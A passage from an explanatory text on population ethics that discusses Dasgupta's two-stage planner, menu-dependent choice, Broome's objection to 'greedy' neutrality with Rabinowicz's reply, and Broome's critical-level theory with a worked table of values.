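Unequal and Equal both contain two million people, but Equal has the higher total and no inequality, so she discards Unequal. Of the two remaining options, Original is better for the first million, so she stays there and refuses step 1.

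Unlike a sophisticated planner, Dasgupta's planner refuses step 1 even if she could lock in Unequal, because Equal is also available and would be fairer to the second million. If she created them, they could complain that she might have shared the land, a complaint nobody has if she doesn't create them.

But if Equal weren't available, she would choose Unequal for the bonus. So adding Equal makes her give up Unequal for Original, although she doesn't choose Equal either. Thornley compares this kind of pattern to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter came back to say there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry.

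The order of the stages matters too. If the planner compared Original and Equal first, she would discard Equal and then choose Unequal over Original. Dasgupta's supporters need to explain why the comparison between populations of equal size should come first. They can argue that it is more impartial, since it doesn't favour people merely because they already existed. They can also say that many theories agree that Equal is better than Unequal, even though they disagree about adding people.

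That impartiality can leave the people who already exist much worse off than they could have been. Suppose a million people live at level 4. They could add 99 million people at level 1 and rise to 200 themselves, for a total of 299 million, or they could add the same number and have everyone live at 3, for a total of 300 million. If the first stage picks the larger total, it discards the option that puts them at 200. They then prefer 4 to 3, so they create nobody and miss a rise to 200 that would have harmed no one. A supporter could avoid this by giving large losses to individuals more weight in the first stage, but the proposal would then need a theory of how much more.

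### Broome against neutrality

The philosopher John Broome asked whether any theory of the value of populations can accommodate the idea that adding people is neutral. In *The welfare economics of population* (1996), he tests three theories against this idea. In his later book *Weighing Lives*, which Rabinowicz discusses, he finds the idea strongly attractive but eventually gives it up.

If adding a person is neutral, the worlds with and without her must be incommensurate, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If adding her at level 2 and adding her at level 7 were both exactly as good as not adding her, they would be as good as each other, even though she would clearly be better off at 7.

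Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels out real losses. We can apply this objection to the planner, leaving out the bonus and assuming that 2 and 7 are both neutral levels.

- Original is incommensurate with Unequal, and Equal is better than Unequal. So Original can't be better than Equal or just as good, or it would also be better than Unequal.
- Original is better than a world where the first million live at 7 and nobody else exists. Adding the second million to that world at 7 gives us Equal, so Equal isn't better than it. Equal therefore can't be better than Original either.

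Original and Equal must then be incommensurate. But going from Original to Equal makes a million people worse off, which is bad, and adds a million people, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome thinks the combined change should be bad.

Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. A change can be neutral because it leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and combining a change like that with a loss should still result in a loss. On his view, adding people makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either, and a change of that kind can affect how we should judge a loss that comes with it.

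If Rabinowicz is right, the planner's critics can no longer say that the combined action is wrong because it makes the world worse. They have to appeal directly to what it does to the first million. Rabinowicz accepts that the same may be true of climate change, on a much larger scale. Climate change will harm many people, but if it also leads to the existence of many others, the world with it might be neither better nor worse than the world without it, a conclusion Broome finds incredible.

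Dasgupta's method avoids greediness in the planner's case, since it ranks Original above Equal. But it conflicts with Broome's assumption that the value of a world depends only on how well off the people in it are, because the planner's preference between Unequal and Original depends on whether Equal is also available.

Broome's own theory has a single neutral level, v. Each person adds to the value of the world by the amount that her welfare exceeds v, or subtracts from it by the amount that she falls short. Without the bonus, and in millions, the planner's outcomes have these values:

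- Original: 10 − v
- Unequal: 12 − 2v
- Equal: 14 − 2v

Step 1 is an improvement if v is below 2, and the two steps together are an improvement if v is below 4.

| Neutral level | Step 1 alone | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | better | better |
| Between 2 and 4 | worse | better |
| Above 4 | worse | worse |

Broome thinks it is vague which neutral level is the right one, so it may also be vague whether the planner should take both steps. But there is no neutral level at which step 1 makes the world better and the two steps together make it worse, so his theory rules out the planner's pattern of choices. Its drawback is that, for any level above 2, it implies that the newcomers in Unequal make the world worse, even though their lives are worth living and they harm nobody.
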